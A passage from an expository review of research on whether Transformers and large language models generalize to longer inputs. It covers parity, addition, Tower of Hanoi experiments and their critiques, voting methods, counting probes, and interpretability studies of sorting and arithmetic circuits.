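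Kazemnejad and colleagues found that written steps improved results on longer problems for addition but not for their other mathematical tasks. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) explain why the format of the steps matters in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. Earlier theorists had proved that, with some setting of its parameters, a Transformer that writes out its steps can carry out any computation. Kraus and colleagues ask instead which problems the idealized learner will continue to solve correctly beyond its training length. They show that, with a fixed vocabulary, this is guaranteed only for problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve at every input length if their components can compare counts. On problems outside that class, the learner must fail at some greater length, though that length may be far beyond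 the training range.

The obstacles are copying text with repeats and finding the latest of several entries about the same thing. Kraus and colleagues remove the first by giving every place in the problem its own label, called a signpost, and adding labels as the problem gets longer. They remove the second by recording changes. If a cell starts at 0 and the record reads "0 to 1", "1 to 0", "0 to 1", there is one more change to 1 than to 0, so the cell now holds 1. The network can get this value by counting the entries, without identifying the latest one. With both devices, the idealized learner can extend any computation to greater lengths.

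Kraus and colleagues also trained real networks on written steps, using problems up to length 30, and tested them on problems up to length 60. For parity, networks that recorded changes reached double the training length, while those using the ordinary format failed. For tracking five objects through rearrangements, signposts let the networks reach 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved this further. These results come from the three best of seven training runs, chosen partly by their scores on longer problems, so they show what such a network can learn rather than what it usually learns.

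### One good run in ten

Retraining the same network can give very different results on long inputs. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random initial weights. Each was trained on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits, with labelled digits, reversed numbers and a position code chosen for the task. All ten were perfect on sums of up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. The best got more than 98 per cent of 100-digit sums right. Changing the order of the training examples had a similar effect, and a single network's accuracy on long sums could rise and fall during training while its accuracy on short ones stayed the same.

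Anil and colleagues found that, on parity, a change in the training settings barely affected performance at lengths within the training range but greatly changed it at lengths outside that range. One network's success on long inputs therefore does not establish that others of the same design have learned the same thing.

The reach of the best networks grew faster than the training length:

| Longest sums in training | Longest sums the network could handle |
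|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits |

Networks trained on 10-digit sums without labels often failed on 11-digit sums by adding a digit next to the right one. They had more trouble finding the digits than adding them. An experimenter who stopped at 10 digits would have concluded that these networks cannot add numbers longer than those in their training.

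The successful networks made a different kind of mistake. Apart from two runs that failed almost completely, more than 90 per cent of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had a single wrong digit, and the errors were spread fairly evenly along the number rather than concentrated on carries. A score of 98 per cent on 100 digits corresponds to about one wrong digit in 5,000, which looks like a general procedure with a low error rate. But the labels came from an ordered set of 102 symbols, so the network would not have enough labels for a sum of 200 digits.

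*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) also reports 98 per cent accuracy on 100-digit sums, using written steps that each copy out the whole problem with a small change. Its results on longer sums vary considerably between runs as well.

### Exact up to a fixed length

Some solvers are right on every input up to a certain length and fail beyond it because they run out of layers. For example, a solver can find the parity of 64 bits by computing the parity of each neighbouring pair, then combining the 32 results in pairs, and so on, reaching the answer after six rounds. A six-layer network that uses one layer per round is exact for up to 64 bits but would need a seventh layer for 65. It doesn't rely on a rule of thumb or memorized answers, but its procedure isn't general, and a test that stopped at 64 bits would not reveal this.

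*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studies such shortcuts for machines that update a small memory one symbol at a time, as the left-to-right procedure for parity does. It proves that a Transformer can always compute the result of a long chain of updates in far fewer layers than there are updates, and finds that ordinary training produces these solutions. For some machines, the number of layers need not grow with the input. A Transformer that fails on longer inputs may therefore be using a computation quite unlike guessing, and the length at which its accuracy drops may reflect the network's depth.

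One remedy is to run the same layers repeatedly, with more passes for longer problems. *ALTA* (2024) describes a hand-written program for such a network that adds two numbers in *N* + 2 passes, where *N* is the number of digits in the longer number. The program made no errors on a sample of sums of 1 to 50 digits, so the design can hold a general procedure, though training did not find this one. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that trained looped networks, with passes matched to the size of the problem, did better on longer inputs than the alternatives tested.

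Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined what two such networks compute. One task gives a starting item and a series of relations to follow, like finding the employer of the sister of Ann's teacher. Training examples had up to 11 relations. In the first network, MR-Loop, a fixed position at the end of the input holds the current item, and each pass applies the next relation to it. The same mechanism kept working beyond the eleventh relation.

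The network broke down on much longer inputs, applying only 5.5 per cent of relations 12 to 19 correctly at length 30. When Liang and colleagues replaced the content of the fixed place with what that place held at the same pass on a matching input of length 20, the figure rose to 83.6 per cent. The network could still apply a relation, but the record it was working from had deteriorated. Accuracy alone would not have distinguished this network from one that had never learned to follow relations.

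The same networks could also succeed on long problems without taking every step. In another task, each step multiplies the current number by a given multiplier, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. Suppose the fixed number is 50 and the last two multipliers are 10 and 5. Starting from *s*, the first step gives 10*s* + 1 and the second gives 50*s* + 6, which leaves a remainder of 6 whatever *s* was, so the earlier steps don't affect the answer. If the fixed number is prime, this happens only when a multiplier is divisible by it.

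MR-Loop solved problems longer than those in its training for all five non-prime numbers that Liang and colleagues tried, but for only one of the three primes. With the non-prime 50, it answered longer problems correctly although the early intermediate results were only weakly detectable inside it. A solver that needs only the last few steps can pass a length test at any length, as the adder that looks three columns to the right nearly does. The prime-number version better tests whether a network works through the whole chain, because an error at any step normally changes the answer.

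## Long problems given to large language models

Unlike researchers who train small networks, people who test a commercial language model can't tell when a problem is longer than any in the model's training data. They can only lengthen the problems and see at what length accuracy falls. The fall is often abrupt, and some researchers have concluded that the models lack a general procedure. But a solver that follows the right procedure and occasionally makes a mistake can produce the same pattern.

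### What occasional slips do

The slip rate, *e*, is the chance of an error at a single step. If it is the same at every step, errors are independent, and any error makes the answer wrong, the solver answers a *T*-step problem correctly with probability (1 − *e*)^*T*.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has become the standard example. A stack of disks stands on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild it on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short procedure works for any number of disks: move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, then move the others on top of it. Each of the two smaller transfers uses the same procedure. A puzzle with *n* disks therefore takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, and each extra disk roughly doubles the work. A solver that knows this procedure and slips once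 in a thousand moves would do as follows:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |

On a graph of success against the number of disks, this solver seems to understand the puzzle up to about seven disks and to lose the ability soon afterwards. Its success falls only because puzzles with more disks give it more chances to make a mistake.

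### Four puzzles of increasing size

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple drew a much stronger conclusion from a fall of this kind. They tested reasoning models from early 2025 on four puzzles of adjustable size. Two were the Tower of Hanoi and the block-stacking puzzle Blocks World. In the third, checker jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row have to change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In the fourth, river crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is also there. A program checked every move.

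Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and o3-mini at two settings. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. They also tested Claude without its reasoning mode and DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary counterpart of R1. The ordinary versions matched or beat the reasoning versions on small puzzles. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones.

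The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got larger, then less near the point of collapse, although most answers were well short of the token limit. On small puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early in its reasoning and then went on to wrong ones. On the largest, it tended to settle on an early wrong solution and never reach a right one.

In a further test, the prompt included an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or for checker jumping. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues had expected a large gain, since carrying out a known method should take much less computation than finding one.

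The checker test is weaker evidence than it appears, because the algorithm Shojaee and colleagues supplied tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends. A model following it still has to search for the solution, which the algorithm was supposed to make unnecessary. Both prompts also offered the algorithm as a scratchpad the model could use, without instructing the model to follow it. The Hanoi result is more informative because the algorithm was the short recursive one. A written copy of the method won't help a model that already knows it but makes mistakes in carrying it out. The Hanoi result therefore suggests a problem with carrying out the steps, as Shojaee and colleagues say, but it doesn't support their broader claim that the models fail to develop a generalizable ability to solve such problems.

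### The June 2025 objections

Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within days. Lawsen had the main idea, ran the experiments and noticed the mistake in the river-crossing puzzle, while Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, did most of the writing. Lawsen thought the model deserved to be first author, but the preprint site's policies did not allow it. A revised version corrects the first version's mistakes about how many tokens a solution needs.

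The clearest objection is that the original study marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible river crossing puzzles. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues keep only the sizes below six. They reply that the models mostly failed from three pairs upward, and that the three-pair puzzle is solvable and takes 11 crossings.

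The objection about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for a 12-disk solution, as Lawsen acknowledges in the revised copy, and most models collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen now argues that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, and cites an output that breaks off for this reason. Shojaee and colleagues respond that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list of moves.

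Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, though there were too few trials for a reliable figure. The program is the same for three disks as for 15, so this test shows whether a model can state the general procedure, not whether it can carry out the 32,767 moves. A model could also have memorised the program, since standard versions are probably in its training data.

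Another possible cause is chance. Language models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so a long list of moves gives many opportunities for an unlucky draw. Lawsen calculates in the reply that a model that gets 99.99 per cent of tokens right would complete 10,000 tokens, about what ten disks need, without error less than 37 per cent of the time. To test this explanation, Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always took the most probable token. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random draws it had solved 18.2 per cent of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. They conclude that random sampling is not the main cause.

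That seems right for the Tower of Hanoi, but the test has limits. The puzzle has only one starting position for each number of disks, so a model run without randomness gives practically the same answer every time, and a single wrong move reduces its score for that size to zero. In Blocks World, removing the randomness moved the collapse from 30 blocks to four, which hardly fits the claim that the collapse stayed where it was. Always taking the most probable token also doesn't prevent slips, because that token may be wrong at some steps.

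### Shorter requests and solvable crossings

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether long answers cause the collapse by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the previous one had reached. The model still failed at about eight disks, so the length of a single answer does not explain the collapse. The result is less informative about whether the model has the right procedure. Eight disks take 255 correct moves however they are divided among requests, and a solver with the right method and a 1 per cent chance of error on each move would solve only about one such puzzle in 13. The experiment had ten trials for each number of disks.

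In another version, two copies of the model took turns and did worse, with failures starting at four disks. In most trials they made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

The river-crossing results were the reverse of the original ones when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that held four. The hardest cases were much smaller, with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

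The large river-crossing puzzles have a simple repeating solution, although Dellibarda Varela and colleagues don't describe it. One pair rows another pair across, returns, and fetches the next, so every actor stays with his own agent, and 100 pairs take 197 crossings. A solver with a 1 per cent chance of error per crossing would succeed only 14 per cent of the time, so Gemini's error rate on this puzzle must have been far lower. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles, because repeating a pattern with new names is easier than keeping track of where eight disks are in the Tower of Hanoi.

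### Where errors fall and whether solvers recover

The position of the first error helps test the slip-rate model. If slips are rare and equally likely at every move, the first error in a failed solution comes near the middle on average, or about move 127 for eight disks. First errors around move 40 or 50 imply a slip rate of roughly 2 per cent. At that rate, a model would solve only about half of all five-disk puzzles, but Claude solved nearly all of them.

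The slip rate must have risen at least tenfold between five and eight disks to produce both results. It did not rise steadily, since Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a sign that the models apply their methods inconsistently. It could also mean that the method stays the same but each step gets harder because the model has more disks to track.

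The shape of the decline provides a second test. As with the column sums, a constant slip rate squares the accuracy each time the length doubles, so a faster fall indicates a slip rate that rises with length. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, expect accuracy to fall faster on long tasks because errors are correlated. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task by using tools, tends to stay confused once it is confused. This lowers the share of a task that the agent completes. But at the same average slip rate, correlated errors raise the share of attempts that are perfect, because the errors are concentrated in fewer attempts. Suppose half the attempts at a ten-disk puzzle have no slips and the other half have a slip rate of 0.2 per cent. The average rate is 0.1 per cent and 56 per cent of attempts succeed, compared with 36 per cent if every attempt has the average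 rate.

Length also mattered much more for some of their tasks than for others. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks that take a human from under five minutes to over two hours. The average share of a software task that the models completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 over that range, but for document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

Repeating the same task can also show whether failures are random. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier test of customer-service tasks, in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61 per cent of first attempts and on all eight attempts for 25 per cent of tasks. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 61 per cent chance of success, the model would have succeeded on all eight attempts for only about 2 per cent of tasks. Some tasks must have been reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard, which random slips don't explain.

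A third test is whether a solver can recover from a mistake. One procedure solves the Tower of Hanoi from any legal position: find the largest disk that is out of place, move the smaller disks out of its way, move it, and repeat. A solver that has this procedure can make a wrong but legal move and still finish, while one that has only learned the usual sequence from the usual start may fail after one wrong move.

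Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 make one move at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and showed the new position, so they could recover from mistakes. Both models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they went in loops. With eight disks, a model that returned to a position repeated a continuation it had already tried there about 40 per cent of the time.

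Slips alone would not produce this behaviour, because the program made a single slip harmless. The behaviour is therefore better evidence of a missing procedure than the original collapse, at least for positions off the usual path. But Su and colleagues ran each test only once and did not try the reasoning versions with the program.

### One move per request

Splitting a puzzle into single moves removes most of the difficulty that length adds. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping, showed them only the current position, and asked for one move and the resulting position. This generally worked better than asking for the whole solution. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's chance of error at any step was at most 8 per cent.

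Voting can remove errors of that kind. The experimenter repeats the request until one answer is ahead of every other by *t* votes. If the right answer comes up with probability *p* each time, it wins with probability at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*t*).

With *p* = 0.92, requiring a lead of three votes gives about one wrong step in 1,500, and requiring a lead of seven gives about one in 27 million. If every step were as reliable as with the larger lead, the chance of solving a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error would be 96 per cent. In 2025, Meyerson and colleagues applied single-step requests, voting and a filter for suspicious answers to the Tower of Hanoi, and Pushkin and Abbé call the result a major breakthrough.

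Success of this kind is a result of the whole system. An ordinary program stores the position, passes it to the model and counts the votes, while the model applies a stated rule to one position at a time. The success is good evidence that the model can carry out each step, but it doesn't show whether the model could sustain a long calculation by itself, just as the letter-puzzle experiments didn't show how much of the analogy-solving the code had done.

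Voting did not work for checker jumping. Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few hard ones o4-mini was wrong more than half the time with 12 or more checkers of each colour, and so was GPT-5.2 with 15. On such steps, more voting makes the right answer less likely to win. If the right answer comes up 40 per cent of the time and the wrong answers agree, the right one wins 23 per cent of the time when a lead of three votes is required, and about 6 per cent when a lead of seven is required.

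Pushkin and Abbé therefore added a look-ahead. When the answers to a single-step request disagreed, the model predicted the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the experimenters pooled the predictions. These are the percentages of puzzles solved:

| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | Single steps | With voting | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
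| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 has high scores for 14 and 16 checkers and none for 15 and 17. A constant slip rate cannot produce this pattern. The model evidently made the same mistake every time in certain positions, which occurred in only some puzzle sizes. Taken alone, this would suggest a set of narrow rules that covers most positions and misses a few.

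The look-ahead results count against that reading. The model often found the right move at a hard position when it worked forward from an earlier one, so it was capable of solving that step. The hard steps also differed between models, so their difficulty does not come from the puzzle alone. A model that repeats an error in every vote may therefore still have the procedure and be misled only by one way of presenting the position.

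### Arithmetic with the steps written out

A puzzle leaves some doubt about whether the model has understood the strategy. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, reduced that doubt by writing out the whole calculation. Each problem gives two numbers and a numbered list of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. Each step uses earlier results, and the model has to return the last one. They tested 15 open models, from 1.5 billion parameters to more than a trillion, on lists of 5 to 95 steps.

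Average accuracy fell from 63 per cent at five steps to 20 per cent at 95. The slip-rate model predicts a much steeper fall, in which a single solver that got 63 per cent of five-step problems right would get about one in 6,000 right at 95 steps. But the average combines strong and weak language models, and a few reliable ones keep it up long after the others have failed, so only the curve for a single language model can test the slip-rate model. Size did little to prevent the decline. Kimi-K2.5, the largest language model, was one of six whose accuracy fell by more than 55 percentage points.

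Steps can also become harder as the list gets longer, because repeated multiplication and division may produce very large or very small numbers. Panda and colleagues found that such factors did not fully explain the decline. Average accuracy also fell by about 24 points, with no added steps, when calculations drew on results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent. The operations were of the same kinds, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the right earlier result.

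The models' written working sometimes contained fewer steps than the list required, and some answers came too early or not at all. A solver that followed every instruction but made arithmetic mistakes would still write out every step. The models also rarely recovered from a wrong first answer. Scores hardly changed when a problem was counted as correct if any answer in the output was right.

### Counting identical letters

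Counting requires neither strategy nor arithmetic. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan tested how well 126 versions of language models counted rows such as "a, a, a, a". The models had no tools and had to answer with one whole number. The test began with 16 rows of about 32 letters each, with exact lengths varying at random. If a model's errors averaged less than 5 per cent of the length, the rows got longer. A model's counting capacity was the longest length at which its average error stayed within that margin.

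Every model could count only up to a limit far below the amount of text it could accept, although newer models often counted further. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted exactly up to a point, then suddenly gave round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true number was very different. Across all the models, 500 was the most common guess. In about 5 per cent of trials, the output contained no valid number.

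As with the lists of cities and chemicals, the round numbers suggest that the models stop counting and start estimating. The sudden change is further evidence, because occasional slips would make the errors grow gradually.

Changing the letter or the separator moved the limit for several models, sometimes with almost no change in the number of tokens. Dai and Fan infer that the models do not have one abstract counter for all symbols. But the difficulty could also lie in recognising the items rather than counting them.

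Reasoning versions often used several times as many tokens as their ordinary counterparts but counted only slightly further, or less far. This is surprising, because a model could copy out the row with a number beside each letter. But to copy a row of identical letters it has to keep track of which one it has reached, and repeated text is a known obstacle to extending written steps to greater lengths. Dai and Fan chose identical letters to remove every landmark, which may have added the auxiliary demand of keeping one's place. A person counting 800 identical letters without pointing at them would probably get lost too, and we wouldn't conclude that they didn't know how to add one.

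Two further experiments went beyond counting items in a plain row. In one, models counted the records in which a key matched the innermost item of a nested structure, and the best model counted up to 416 matches before its counting broke down. In the other, GPT-5.4-mini counted between 32 and 96 markers while also answering a test question. Reasoning and coding questions increased its counting errors more than irrelevant code of the same length did. A second counting task also interfered less than those questions. Dai and Fan conclude that problem-solving and counting compete for the same limited resource.

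### Finite states or a failing counter

To look for that resource, Dai and Fan examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model made its first counting error at 27 letters and then kept repeating answers such as 60. While it counted correctly, a weighted sum of many of its internal values rose in step with the count. Beyond the limit, this relationship disappeared. Even when the experimenters supplied the form of the correct answer, the model's preference for the right number shrank sharply near the limit and sometimes reversed.

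They then replaced parts of this activity with activity from rows of other lengths. With ten letters in the prompt, this could change the model's answer, so the activity plays a causal part in counting. Replacing it at the letters changed the answer in the middle layers, around layer 31 of 62, while replacing it at the last position before the answer worked only in late layers, at about layer 51. The model therefore seems to build up a count along the row and later transfer it to the place where the answer begins.

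On this basis, Dai and Fan argue that models count with a limited supply of internal states, as a person counts on his fingers, and only appear to follow a rule. The limit itself proves little, because every physical counter has one. A four-digit odometer follows the same rule at every mile up to 9,999 and then fails all at once. Whether the model follows a rule depends on whether it learned each count separately or produces each from the last in the same way. The dependence on particular symbols favours separate states, and so does the finding that no single component rose steadily with the count. But an orderly signal that rises with every letter is also what a common rule would produce.

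It is also uncertain whether the count is lost beyond the limit. The experimenters fitted their direction only to rows that the model had counted correctly, so when later activity no longer follows it, the count may be gone or may have taken another form. They tried to rescue 40 failed counts by moving the activity back to where the direction predicted it should be, but this did not work reliably. That result is equally likely whether the count was gone or the direction captured only part of it. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* traced similar errors in other models to a failure to pass information on to the output, which suggests that a model can represent a count that doesn't reach its output. Training a readout on the failed rows as well, and testing it on new ones, would show whether Gemma still represents the number.

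## Checking the tests against the computation inside the model

Researchers have studied both the answers and the internal computation of some small networks, and of larger networks doing short sums. Their findings let us check the conclusions an experimenter would have drawn from a behavioural test alone.

Each layer of a Transformer has one or more attention mechanisms, called heads, followed by a large set of neurons that processes the information at each token separately. Researchers use two main methods to find out which of these components matter for a task. Ablation switches off a component, for instance by fixing its output at zero or at its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the answers get. Activation patching runs the network on two inputs, such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", and copies one component's activity from the second run into the first. If the answer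 then moves from 158 towards 38, it depends on information that this component carries. A circuit is a small set of components that can still do the task when the experimenter neutralises all the others.

### Two ways to sort a list

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small Transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. The networks had no position codes and two attention layers with one head each, although one layer is enough for this task. They differed only in their random initial weights, and all learned to sort lists of 16 perfectly.

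The experimenters then removed the second attention layer from each finished network. Some networks still sorted every list, while others got almost none right. Gatmiry and colleagues call these single-stage and two-stage solutions. Ordinary test questions could not have separated them, but other tests did:

| | One-stage networks | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random lists of 16 | Perfect | Perfect |
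| The same lists, second attention layer removed | Perfect | Almost none right |
| Consecutive numbers in jumbled order | Fail | Right |
| Longer random lists | Fail | Almost perfect |

Longer lists are harder to sort because their numbers lie closer together. If a list contains *K* numbers drawn from 1 to *N*, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1). With numbers from 1 to 256, the gap is about 15 for a list of 16, about 2 for a list of 128, and 1 for a list of all 256. The attention head in a one-stage network spreads its attention over about 3.6 candidates for the next number, and the rest of the network has to pick the right one. In a two-stage network, each head attends to only about 1.5 candidates. On lists eight times as long, the first attention layer attends to 8.7 candidates in the one-stage network and 3.1 in the two-stage network.

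The one-stage networks' weakness is therefore already present at the training length. They fail on a jumbled run such as 41 to 56, although it contains only 16 numbers. Random testing would never have found this, because the chance that 16 numbers drawn from 256 are consecutive is about 2 in 10²³. For comparison, each network trained on roughly 250 million lists. The length test did expose the fault, but an experimenter who suspected that close numbers were the problem could have exposed it with lists of the training length.

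How badly one-stage networks fail depends on their training. Those trained on lists of 32 still got 89 per cent of positions right in a fully consecutive list, and those trained on lists of 64 got every position right.

Every network, including the two-stage ones, failed abruptly when the jump from one number to the next exceeded a certain size, although two-stage networks usually coped with larger jumps. Random lists have smaller jumps as they get longer, so testing on longer lists is less likely to reveal this weakness. A list of low numbers followed by one very high number would be a harder test than a list of 200 random ones. An almost perfect score at every greater length therefore did not rule out failures on some short lists.

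Gatmiry and colleagues also tested what each of the two attention layers does. When they removed the second layer, most two-stage networks still chose the right next number if it was only one higher than the last. For larger gaps, the networks needed the second layer. When they forced its attention onto a different number, the network nearly always output that number instead. Forcing the first layer's attention in the same way had almost no direct effect once the gap reached 20. The first layer also seems to set an upper limit for the second layer's search. In a minority of two-stage networks, removing the second layer caused errors even at a gap of one, so two-stage networks do not all use the same solution.

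With the same task and training examples, the starting weights determined which solution a network learned. When both layers started with random weights of the same typical size, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. Making the second layer's starting weights 30 per cent larger produced only two-stage networks, and making the first layer's 20 per cent larger produced none.

Whether a network sorted longer lists well depended on more than the number of stages. Networks with two heads in each layer did so even when they used only the first layer, while the failures occurred in one-stage solutions with a single head.

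### The reverse pattern for finding a minimum

In a second task, the same kind of network had to name the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Networks again differed in whether they needed the second attention layer, but this time the one-stage networks did better on longer lists.

The two-stage networks made errors when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is rare in short lists and common in long ones. One-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that repeats require more precise attention. If a list contains one copy of the smallest number and *n* copies of the second-smallest, the smallest needs an attention score more than log *n* higher to receive more attention than all *n* copies together.

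A third task, paying out a sum by repeatedly taking the largest coin that fits, gave a less clear result. Networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with more kinds of coin, but they formed a continuous range instead of two groups.

A length failure therefore shows that inputs typical of greater lengths expose a weakness in the solution, but not which solution the network uses. Inferring a one-stage solution from a length failure, as the sorting networks would suggest, would misclassify most of the minimum-finding networks. The sorting result also counts against the common assumption that the simpler of two solutions will carry over better to new inputs.

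### Neurons for ranges and remainders

The claim that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics rests on a search of four models, mainly Llama3-8B, for the components that affect their answers. Nikankin and colleagues used short problems, such as "226 − 68 =", that the model solved correctly. They then replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on an unrelated problem, and measured how much this lowered the probability of the right answer and raised the probability of the unrelated problem's answer.

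Llama3-8B needed only six attention heads for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication. The main heads copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the last position in the problem. Neurons at that position produce the answer, starting from about the middle of the network.

To measure how much of the model's behaviour the circuit explains, Nikankin and colleagues used a quantity called faithfulness:

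(*c* − *z*) / (*m* − *z*)

Each letter stands for the score of the correct answer divided by the score of the model's top-ranked answer. This ratio is *c* when only the circuit works normally, *m* for the whole model, and *z* when every component is fixed at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. The average over the four operations was 0.96. This does not mean the circuit got 96 per cent of the problems right, since a correct answer can score nearly as high as the top-ranked one and still rank below it. The measurement covers only problems the model had solved, so it does not test whether the circuit explains the model's mistakes.

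Within the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough for high faithfulness, for a total of 3,200 per operation. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of them responded to every pair of numbers up to 300 and found recognisable patterns. One neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and another to additions in which one of the numbers leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Others respond to a digit in a certain place or to two equal numbers.

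A program then labelled the neurons. For each neuron and each possible rule, it listed the problems the rule should cover and the same number of problems on which the neuron was most active. For some rules it also considered which answers the neuron promotes. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60 per cent, the neuron received that rule as a label. A neuron could have several labels, and 91 per cent of the important neurons had at least one.

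Two ablation tests support the labels. In one, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons with a given label. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, on problems covered by that label's rule, and fell less on other problems. In the other, they switched off the neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem, which reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, switching off 25 such neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

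A rule-of-thumb solver with a missing rule gets a whole group of sums wrong, so Nikankin and colleagues checked whether the model's mistakes occurred where few rules applied. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems with wrong answers had slightly more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons' combined push towards the right answer was a little weaker. A solver made of overlapping rules can therefore make scattered errors, which an experimenter who saw only the answers might mistake for the occasional slips of a general procedure.

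The labels are weaker evidence against an algorithm than they seem, because any adder needs components that respond to patterns in the numbers. In the base-ten column adder, the part that writes the last digit would respond to all sums ending in 3, and the program would label it a heuristic. The case for a bag of heuristics depends on the neurons contributing independently to the answer, which the ablation tests make plausible but do not establish. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types of rule themselves and may have imposed human categories on the model. They also note that a model that receives digits as separate tokens might compute differently.

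### Numbers on a dial

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in Llama3.1-8B, a close relative of the third. They looked first at how the models represent a whole number, then at what single neurons do. On sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent.

The activity for a number *a* follows a pattern that they call a helix. One part of it grows steadily with *a*. The other parts go round in circles, returning to the same point every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The nine values that describe the pattern are *a* itself and, for each period *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100, the pair

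cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*).

Each circle works like a clock face, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The hand's final position follows from identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. For 36 + 57, the hand on the ten-position dial starts at 6 and moves 7 places to 3, which gives the last digit. The hand on the hundred-position dial moves from 36 to 93. Neighbouring numbers on that dial are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slightly inaccurate reading might be 92 or 94, but the ten-position dial shows that the last digit is 3. The part that grows steadily rules out 193, which has the same position as 93 on both dials.

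To test whether the models use this pattern, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the nine-value helix description of a number in place of its real activity. At the best layer in GPT-J, the real activity raised the score of the right answer by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a standard statistical summary of the same size by 6.13. A helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no such effect. On some other tasks the helix did worse than the statistical summary, for example 5.16 against 6.65 when the model multiplied by 1.5, so the models must also use some structure that the helix leaves out.

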